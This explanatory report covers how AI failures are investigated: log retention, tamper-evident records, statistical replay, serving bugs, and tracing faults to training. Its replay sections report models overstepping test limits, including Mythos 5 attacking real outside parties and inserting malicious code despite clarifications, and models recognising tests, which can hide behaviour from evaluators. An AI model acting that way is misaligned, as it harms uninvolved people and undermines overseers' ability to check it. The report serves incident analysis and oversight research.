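| Consumer chats with Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer data that users let Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
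| Chats that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Feedback and bug reports sent to Anthropic | 5 years |

Both companies may keep data longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's descriptions of its default don't quite match. The newer one, *API and data retention*, states that Anthropic does not retain API conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models.

Anthropic's multi-year retention periods cover only flagged chats, feedback, and consumer data that users let it train on. A dangerous answer about a heater breaks no usage rule, so a safety classifier would probably not flag it. If the injured customer complained six weeks later, the developer could well have deleted its copy, and the investigation would depend on what the heater company had kept. If the customer had sent the developer a bug report at once, the developer may keep that copy for years.

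Users have good reasons to want their conversations deleted. They tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and stored conversations can leak or end up in a lawsuit. European data-protection law also requires "data minimisation", holding no more personal data than a purpose needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that researchers have yet to examine in depth how to balance data minimisation against the value of detailed logs. Replacing names with codes helps only partly, because it can be undone by attacks described in research that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

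Some business customers contract for zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. Even under these contracts, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data storage to use its new Fable and Mythos models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Business customers objected, and Anthropic is now phasing in an option to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In the meantime, some customers can have zero retention for internal uses. The 30-day rule remains the default, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

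OpenAI chose a similar arrangement in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a plan in which automated systems look for misuse across related requests, while the customer either keeps the content or holds the encryption keys to it. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share more to support an investigation.

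Companies designed these arrangements to catch misuse, and explaining accidents is at most a side benefit. Customer-held storage is still better for investigators than no storage if the customer keeps the data long enough and hands it over. A customer whose own system prompt caused the harm may be reluctant to share the data.

A court can override all of these periods, as happened to OpenAI in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The magistrate judge's order of 13 May 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), directed the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI (2025) replied the next day that this meant disregarding its "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions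 of people. Wang refused to reconsider, and in June a district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. OpenAI did not tell users that it was keeping their deleted chats until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

The duty ended on 26 September 2025. An October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) added that the newspaper was still demanding some data from April to September.

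The case shows that a developer can suspend deletion when it has to. But the order is a poor model for incident investigation, because it covered the chats of huge numbers of people with no connection to the dispute and came too late for anything OpenAI had already deleted. Aviation rules require an operator to preserve the wreckage and records of one aircraft from the moment of the accident. A comparable rule for AI could freeze the affected sessions, along with the version and settings that served them, as soon as someone reports harm. That would intrude on far fewer people, but it would work only if the report arrived before routine deletion.

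### Making the record trustworthy

A log is poor evidence if the system under investigation can rewrite it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that either blocks changes to existing entries or makes tampering evident.

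A common way to make tampering evident is to give each log entry a cryptographic fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, recalculating the fingerprints from that entry onward gives different values from the recorded ones. Whoever controls the whole log could replace all the recorded fingerprints, so somebody else needs to hold a copy of a recent one. The method can't detect entries that were false from the start or events the system never logged.

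*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes keeping two parallel records to catch false entries. The agent writes its own account of what it did and why, while separate programs record its tool traffic, commands and file changes. After the session, another process scores how well the agent's account matches the separate record. This would expose actions the agent invented or concealed. It could not verify the agent's stated reasons, because no independent record of them exists.

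There is less agreement on what the law should require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on a goal of audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. But *Agentic process evidence* compared the texts of the EU's AI Act and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and found that neither defines a format for logging an agent's session. The Act's logging rule also covers only "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, so it does not apply to every product built on a general-purpose model. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months, so one that relied on a developer's 30-day copy would not comply.

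More detailed proposals exist. A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls for logs of an agent's critical actions that include who approved them, when, with what parameters and with what result. In November 2026, drafts before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, proposed a common audit-trail format and "receipts" for both actions an agent carried out and actions that someone declined. Such drafts are not binding, and many never become standards.

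*No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which cites both drafts, examines a stricter "fail-closed" design, in which the system withholds a decision if the evidence for it is incomplete. This would prevent the gaps in the record that investigators now run into, but a logging fault could stop the agent from working.

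## Replaying a failure and testing causes outside the weights

With good enough records, investigators can replay a failure by recreating the situation that led to it, either unchanged or with one element altered, and running the model again. AI failures are easier to investigate than plane crashes in this respect, because crash investigators can't repeat the same flight a thousand times. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so investigators have to compare failure rates across many runs.

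### From a suspicion to a cause

Take the heater assistant again, and suppose investigators suspect the instruction never to send customers to a technician. They would go through five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. They load the saved model version, settings and full context, and run the conversation until the model again tells the customer to open the casing. If it never does, the failure may be rare, or the record may lack something that mattered.
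2. Estimate its rate. They run the unchanged conversation 1,000 times and get the dangerous advice 20 times, or 2%. They have to settle beforehand what counts as dangerous, because a person or another model must grade every answer.
3. Change one element. They take out the technician instruction and leave everything else alone.
4. Compare the rates. In 1,000 more runs the advice appears five times, or 0.5%.
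5. Restore the element. They put the instruction back, then run fresh samples both with it and without it. If the rate rises and falls with the instruction again, chance is an unlikely explanation.

An investigator who tests several possible causes needs the last step, a second round of testing, because it rules out most false alarms. Someone who tests all eight layers of a system, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a one in three chance of wrongly blaming at least one layer (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

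The instruction in this example is also only a partial cause, since the advice still appears in 0.5% of runs without it.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Most of the variation between replays comes from the random choice of words. Investigators can reduce it by reusing the random seed, or by setting the temperature to zero so that the software should always pick the most probable word. Neither guarantees an identical answer, because the same calculation can be rounded slightly differently depending on the hardware and how requests are grouped. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the software picks.

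Software faults can add to this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a bug found in December 2024. Two parts of a calculation used different levels of precision and produced different results for which word was most probable, so the software occasionally dropped that word even at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero can also hide the failure under investigation. If the product ran at a higher temperature, the model may give the dangerous answer only when the software picks a less likely word.

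Small differences grow when the model is an agent. One changed search query brings back a different page, which affects every later step. The outside world changes too, so investigators usually have another model simulate the tools' replies.

A single transcript can record a very unusual outcome. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during testing. An internal research model had attacked several of these systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Anyone reading only the original transcript would wrongly conclude that the model stops once it knows a target is real.

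Anthropic then changed one element at a time. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to 0%. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real raised the rate to 100%, while a statement that the environment was simulated reduced it to 0%. A neutral opening gave 14%, which is the fairest comparison for the other two openings because inserting any text may change what the model does next.

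### How many replays are enough

The number depends on the size of the difference. If the failure rate is *p*₁ with the suspected element and *p*₂ without it, a common approximation for the replays needed in each condition is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the element makes no difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80% power). For rates of 2% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 860 replays per condition, so the heater investigators' 1,000 were enough.

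| Rate with the element | Rate without it | Replays per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | about 17 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 860 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | about 8,700 |

Rare failures are the hardest to reproduce. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 replays (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and investigators would need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a busy service it could still happen every day, so users may keep reporting a failure that the developer has tried and failed to reproduce.

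These calculations assume that the replays are independent, but often they aren't. Anthropic notes that repeated draws from the same point in a transcript are highly correlated, so extra draws add little precision to a conclusion about the model's general behaviour. Running one customer's conversation 860 times gives a good estimate for that conversation, but investigators need many different conversations to learn whether the technician instruction endangers customers generally.

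Investigators can save effort by running more tests where the result is still uncertain. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an open-source tool, optstop, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Investigators have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because if they check after every few runs and stop as soon as the difference looks convincing, they will find too many false causes.

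### Replaying the July 2026 attack

The most thorough public replay study concerns a model under test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

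In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may therefore have attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction.

When the transcript of a long run becomes too long for a model to take in, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the live internet.

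Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet access and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted a continuation as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared one.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 continuations. The number dropped to three out of 25 only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

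Twenty-five runs per condition is few by the standards of the table above, but enough to detect a difference this large. Allowing for chance, 25 attacks in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 86% or more, and three in 25 with a rate of about 3% to 31%. The study has too few runs to show whether the risk that remains under the explicit ban is small or considerable.

Mistaking the maintainer for a simulation was probably not the root cause, because correcting the mistake didn't prevent the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" as an explanation, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's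 answers, was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such a file.

Anthropic had to revise a similar diagnosis of its own incidents. In July it attributed the incidents to the models' belief that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, after replays and other tests, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

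There are two reasons to be careful with the UK AISI result. First, the replays began after the model had started its attack, and a model tends to continue what it is doing. Anthropic measured this tendency in the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. Second, a clarification inside a long summary may have less effect than the same words in a fresh instruction, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that operators would often put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message.

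The baseline wasn't an exact replay either. The original summary described real people in misleading terms, and the researchers replaced these terms with neutral ones in every condition, including the one with no clarifications. This is reasonable for testing the effect of further information, but it means the study did not measure how much the original wording contributed.

The result also does not show that Mythos 5 ignores all information about its targets. In Anthropic's incident, moderate evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did. In every replay, one unambiguous line placed immediately before the model's next step stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

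### When a model suspects a test

A replay of an agent is usually a simulation, and the model may detect this. The replay can then overstate the danger, because the model may do things to targets it treats as fake that it would not do to real people, or understate it, because the model may behave better than usual if it detects that its conduct is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in the models' written reasoning. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays included reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated, so the researchers think their main conclusions about that model hold. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it showed too much awareness of the simulation.

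They had the same difficulty in a broader test with 100 invented hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2%. Newer Anthropic models almost never attacked, but they raised that possibility much more often. The improvement could come from better training or from the models getting better at recognising tests.

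Discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation would not solve this, because a model can also call a real situation simulated. Mythos 5 did so, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use. They recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

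Comparing the failure rates with and without the suspected element is more useful than relying on either rate alone. If the simulation is equally unconvincing in both conditions, the difference can still be informative even when neither rate matches the real-world rate. Anthropic likewise trusts comparisons more than absolute rates, because the models that grade its replays may be miscalibrated. The comparison fails if editing the replay itself makes the model more suspicious that it is being tested, so investigators have to check how often the model mentions a test in each condition.

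### Faults in the surrounding software

The same method applies when the suspected cause is a server or a line of code. The best public examples come from deployed products. Besides its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent, in April 2026. xAI gave shorter explanations of two incidents with Grok.

| Fault | Layer | Who noticed | When it was live |
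|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Serving stack | Users | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms |
| Claude's answers contained stray characters | Serving stack | Users | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| A compiler bug dropped the likeliest word | Serving stack | Anthropic on one model, users on another | Late August to 4 and 12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Scaffolding | Users | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
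| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Scaffolding | Users | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code had to keep its text short | System prompt | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 16 to 20 April 2026 |
| Grok brought up "white genocide" | System prompt | Users | 14 May 2025 |
| Grok posted antisemitic remarks | Scaffolding and system prompt | xAI, by its own account | About 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025 |

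#### Three serving bugs at once

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, and by then three separate bugs were active.

The first bug sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so one customer could have problems for a week while a colleague noticed none.

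The second bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third was the hardest to diagnose. Anthropic had added a workaround for the December 2024 precision bug. In August it fixed what it believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Its engineers didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chips. The fault caused a shortcut for finding the most probable words to sometimes return completely wrong ones, but only with certain groupings of requests and certain model configurations.

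An ordinary replay could miss this fault because the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. The result could also change with the operations that ran beforehand or with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution. That was sensible for users, but it left open whether the bug had ever affected Sonnet 4.

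Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on scores may also have been too small to detect. If a model normally gets 80% on a test of 500 questions and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers, the score falls by about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8 points. A test also has to run on the affected servers to find a routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

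The overlapping bugs also misled the engineers. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together the complaints looked like random decline with no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load change, which seemed routine. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback.

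The second and third bugs didn't affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, which suggested that the cause was in Anthropic's own servers rather than the weights. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, Anthropic announced on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations.

#### Three changes to Claude Code

Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic quickly ruled out the API and the software that ran the model, which narrowed the search to Claude Code and two related products, but finding the causes still took weeks.

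One was Anthropic's deliberate choice to lower the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users found the program less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision after about a month.

Another was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made a change. To save money when users came back after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, but the code cleared it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools, and some users reached their usage limits sooner.

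The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers were therefore testing something slightly different from what customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

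The last cause was a new line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the new line caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7. The drop with the older model mattered because the prompt change had shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so customers could easily have blamed the new model. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes roughly 2,900 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

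The timing of public complaints was a poor guide to any of these causes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed the first change and released a fix for the second, but before it introduced the third. An investigator who looked only for faults active on that day could have missed all three. When a product changes this often, searching back through its versions becomes a separate task.

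#### Grok's instructions

xAI traced both Grok episodes to text that the model received, but the text got there in different ways. xAI blamed the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users had spotted them on X, the social network where Grok posts publicly, and xAI gave its explanation the following day.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code that fed the chatbot brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and temporarily took the bot offline after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and started publishing the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's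 AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that one instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

xAI was much faster than Anthropic, but it had an easier fault to detect. A chatbot that works properly should practically never call itself "MechaHitler", so a handful of examples is strong evidence that something has changed. Slightly worse code is different, because every model writes some bad code. The same contrast appears among Anthropic's serving bugs: the one that put Thai words into English answers lasted eight days, while the misrouting lasted a month.

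The Grok explanations are harder to check than the replay studies. Outsiders can read the current prompt now that it is published, but they can't run the July configuration with and without the old instructions. xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, and removing a bad instruction may well be enough to stop the posts. But that fix doesn't explain why the model praised Hitler when told to match other people's tone, instead of refusing, which requires looking at how the model was trained.

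## Tracing a failure to training

Anthropic's engineers found the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt by removing lines and measuring the effect. This method doesn't work for a fault in the weights, which have no separate lines to remove. Training software processes an enormous number of examples in small batches, and after each batch it slightly adjusts billions of weights to make the desired output more probable. Each example changes a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many kinds of answer, so an engineer at xAI could not stop Grok praising Hitler by resetting a single weight.

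Developers choose the training data, the reward signals and the order of training, so investigators look for causes there. Their findings can have three strengths. They may find a correlation, where the failure and the suspected data or reward occur together. They may demonstrate that a model trained without the suspected element fails less often. Or they may explain the mechanism by which training produced the failure, with evidence for each step.

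A removal test can establish a root cause that a correlation can only suggest, even if nobody understands the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism helps with prediction, because a developer who understands why one reward went wrong is more likely to spot the next bad one.

### Comparing checkpoints

The method that needs the fewest resources compares checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A model usually first learns to predict text from a huge collection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers, and later stages reward some answers over others. If the checkpoint before a stage behaves well and the one after it behaves badly, the fault probably entered during that stage. Investigators only have to run both checkpoints on the same prompts enough times to compare failure rates, as they would in a replay.

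*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, compared OLMo 2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training stage uses pairs of answers, one labelled "accepted" and the other "rejected". OLMo 2's developer publishes the model's intermediate checkpoints. The study used laboratory tests, not incidents in public use. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but tended to comply if the user also asked for no more than 50 words. The researchers measured the change on 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each.

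A later training stage can also partly reverse the effects of an earlier one. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

To find differences between two models, somebody has to know which prompts to try, which is hard when the change is rare or unexpected. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has built "diffing agents", AI agents that write their own prompts to search for these differences and then check what they find.

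### Searching the data and the rewards

Investigators who know the training stage still have a lot of data to search. OLMo 2's DPO data contains about 378,000 pairs. They can search these for the behaviour itself, using keywords or a model that grades each example. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an automated search for odd correlations in the data behind Tulu 3, another open model. It reports that maths prompts in a particular format made the model add the phrase "I hope it is correct".

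If training used rewards, investigators can also check whether answers with the unwanted behaviour regularly scored higher than other answers to the same task. If they did, the reward may have caused the behaviour. Comparing answers to different tasks can mislead, because a behaviour that is common on easy tasks may appear alongside high scores even if the reward doesn't favour it.

### The goblins

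OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind in a deployed product. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the chatbot's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

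The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it [(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)].

This figure alone doesn't implicate training. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, so it could have produced some mentions of goblins without any fault in the weights. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

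Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The model had produced these answers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which it tries out answers and receives scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

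Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward alone did not explain the mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Training with the prompt had apparently also changed the model's behavior without it.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could have reinforced itself. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and the next round of training then teaches the habit directly, without any reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further checks added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect creatures, but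 found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of the listed creatures, or any other animal, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

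The evidence implicating the reward is a strong correlation, supported by several independent checks. The proposed mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI had evidence for several of its steps, but it published neither an experiment measuring how much the reused outputs contributed nor a test of removing the reward. The drop in March came after OpenAI withdrew a personality from the product, along with its system prompt, and the weights may not have changed. Even if a later model is free of goblins, that alone would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data mattered, because OpenAI did both together.

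### Estimating the influence of one example

"Goblin" is easy to search for. A tendency to give in to users has no keyword, and the examples that taught it may not look like it. Influence functions try to avoid this problem by estimating how the model's behaviour would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula:

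*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | The training example under suspicion |
| *I*(*z*) | Its influence score |
| *θ* | The model's weights at the end of training |
| *f*(*θ*) | A number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the dangerous heater advice |
| *L*(*z*, *θ*) | The loss, which is high when the model gives the example's text a low probability |
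| ∇ | The gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases |
| ᵀ | Transpose, which here means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results |
| *H* | The Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes with each pair of weights |
| *H*⁻¹ | The inverse of that table |

The rightmost term, the loss gradient, gives (with the minus sign) the direction in which this example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian then adjusts for the rest of the data, which constrains the weights more in some directions than in others. Finally, the gradient of *f* converts this movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that more weight on the example should strengthen the behaviour. Removing the example from a dataset of *N* examples should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

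Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇*f* = 2, *H* = 4 and ∇*L* = −3. The score is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, deleting the one being scored should lower *f* by about 0.0015.

A real model has billions of weights, so its Hessian would have billions of billions of entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Common corrections for this problem change what the score measures, so it no longer matches the effect of leaving out one example.

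#### How well the estimates predict retraining

The best results come from a method that avoids most of these approximations. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion weights, several times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data. Their predictions of the losses on test examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while older methods did no better than random guessing.

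MAGIC achieves this by following the effect of each example through every step of the training run. It needs the same starting weights and data order, because two runs on identical data can otherwise produce different models. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so many standard procedures have to be modified first. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) says that such methods also require a separate run for every prediction, and presents two algorithms meant to reduce that computation. An investigator trying to explain one disastrous answer might accept the extra computation. But the 0.97 is for random deletions and test losses, and it doesn't establish that the method can find the cause of a harmful pattern of behavior.

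The approximate methods have done poorly at tracing habits. Luo and colleagues studied whether four open-weight models would decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning examples, selected 2.5% from either end of the ranking, and retrained the models with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted.

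When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the answers in the same examples, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. This could mislead an investigator, because fixing a fault by rewriting those examples would not prove that the original versions had caused it.

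Tracing a failure to training is hard partly because the same lesson usually occurs many times in the data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found less than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC, an approximation that needs more computation, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents that mimicked the wording of the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

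Yu and colleagues traced some of these failures to the usual loss. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a word, so the words the model has learned best count least. A word predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its signal. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. With these changes, several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents on a synthetic benchmark.

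In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern or a fact, then looked at cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For one construction, the best method's ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern up to 86% of the time. For another, the figure was only about 30%, though an ordinary keyword search found the pattern every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

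Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related to the answer. In one setting, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame", which is a concern if a developer uses a ranking to accuse a data supplier.

The scores are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting the size of the effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing highly ranked sentences hurt the models' grammar more than removing random ones, but the scores did not necessarily predict by how much. The scores can also miss a group of redundant sentences whose removal has an effect only when all of them are gone.

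### Comparing internal features

An investigator can also look for changes inside the model with "model diffing", which compares the features of two models, such as the versions from before and after a bad round of fine-tuning. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany a recognisable idea, such as legal language or flattery. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many of these patterns.

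*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a two-step version that OpenAI had used. Researchers first select the features whose activity differs most between the models. They then strengthen or suppress each selected feature while the model answers, which is called "steering", and check whether the bad behaviour changes. They need this second step because the features that changed most may be unrelated to the failure.

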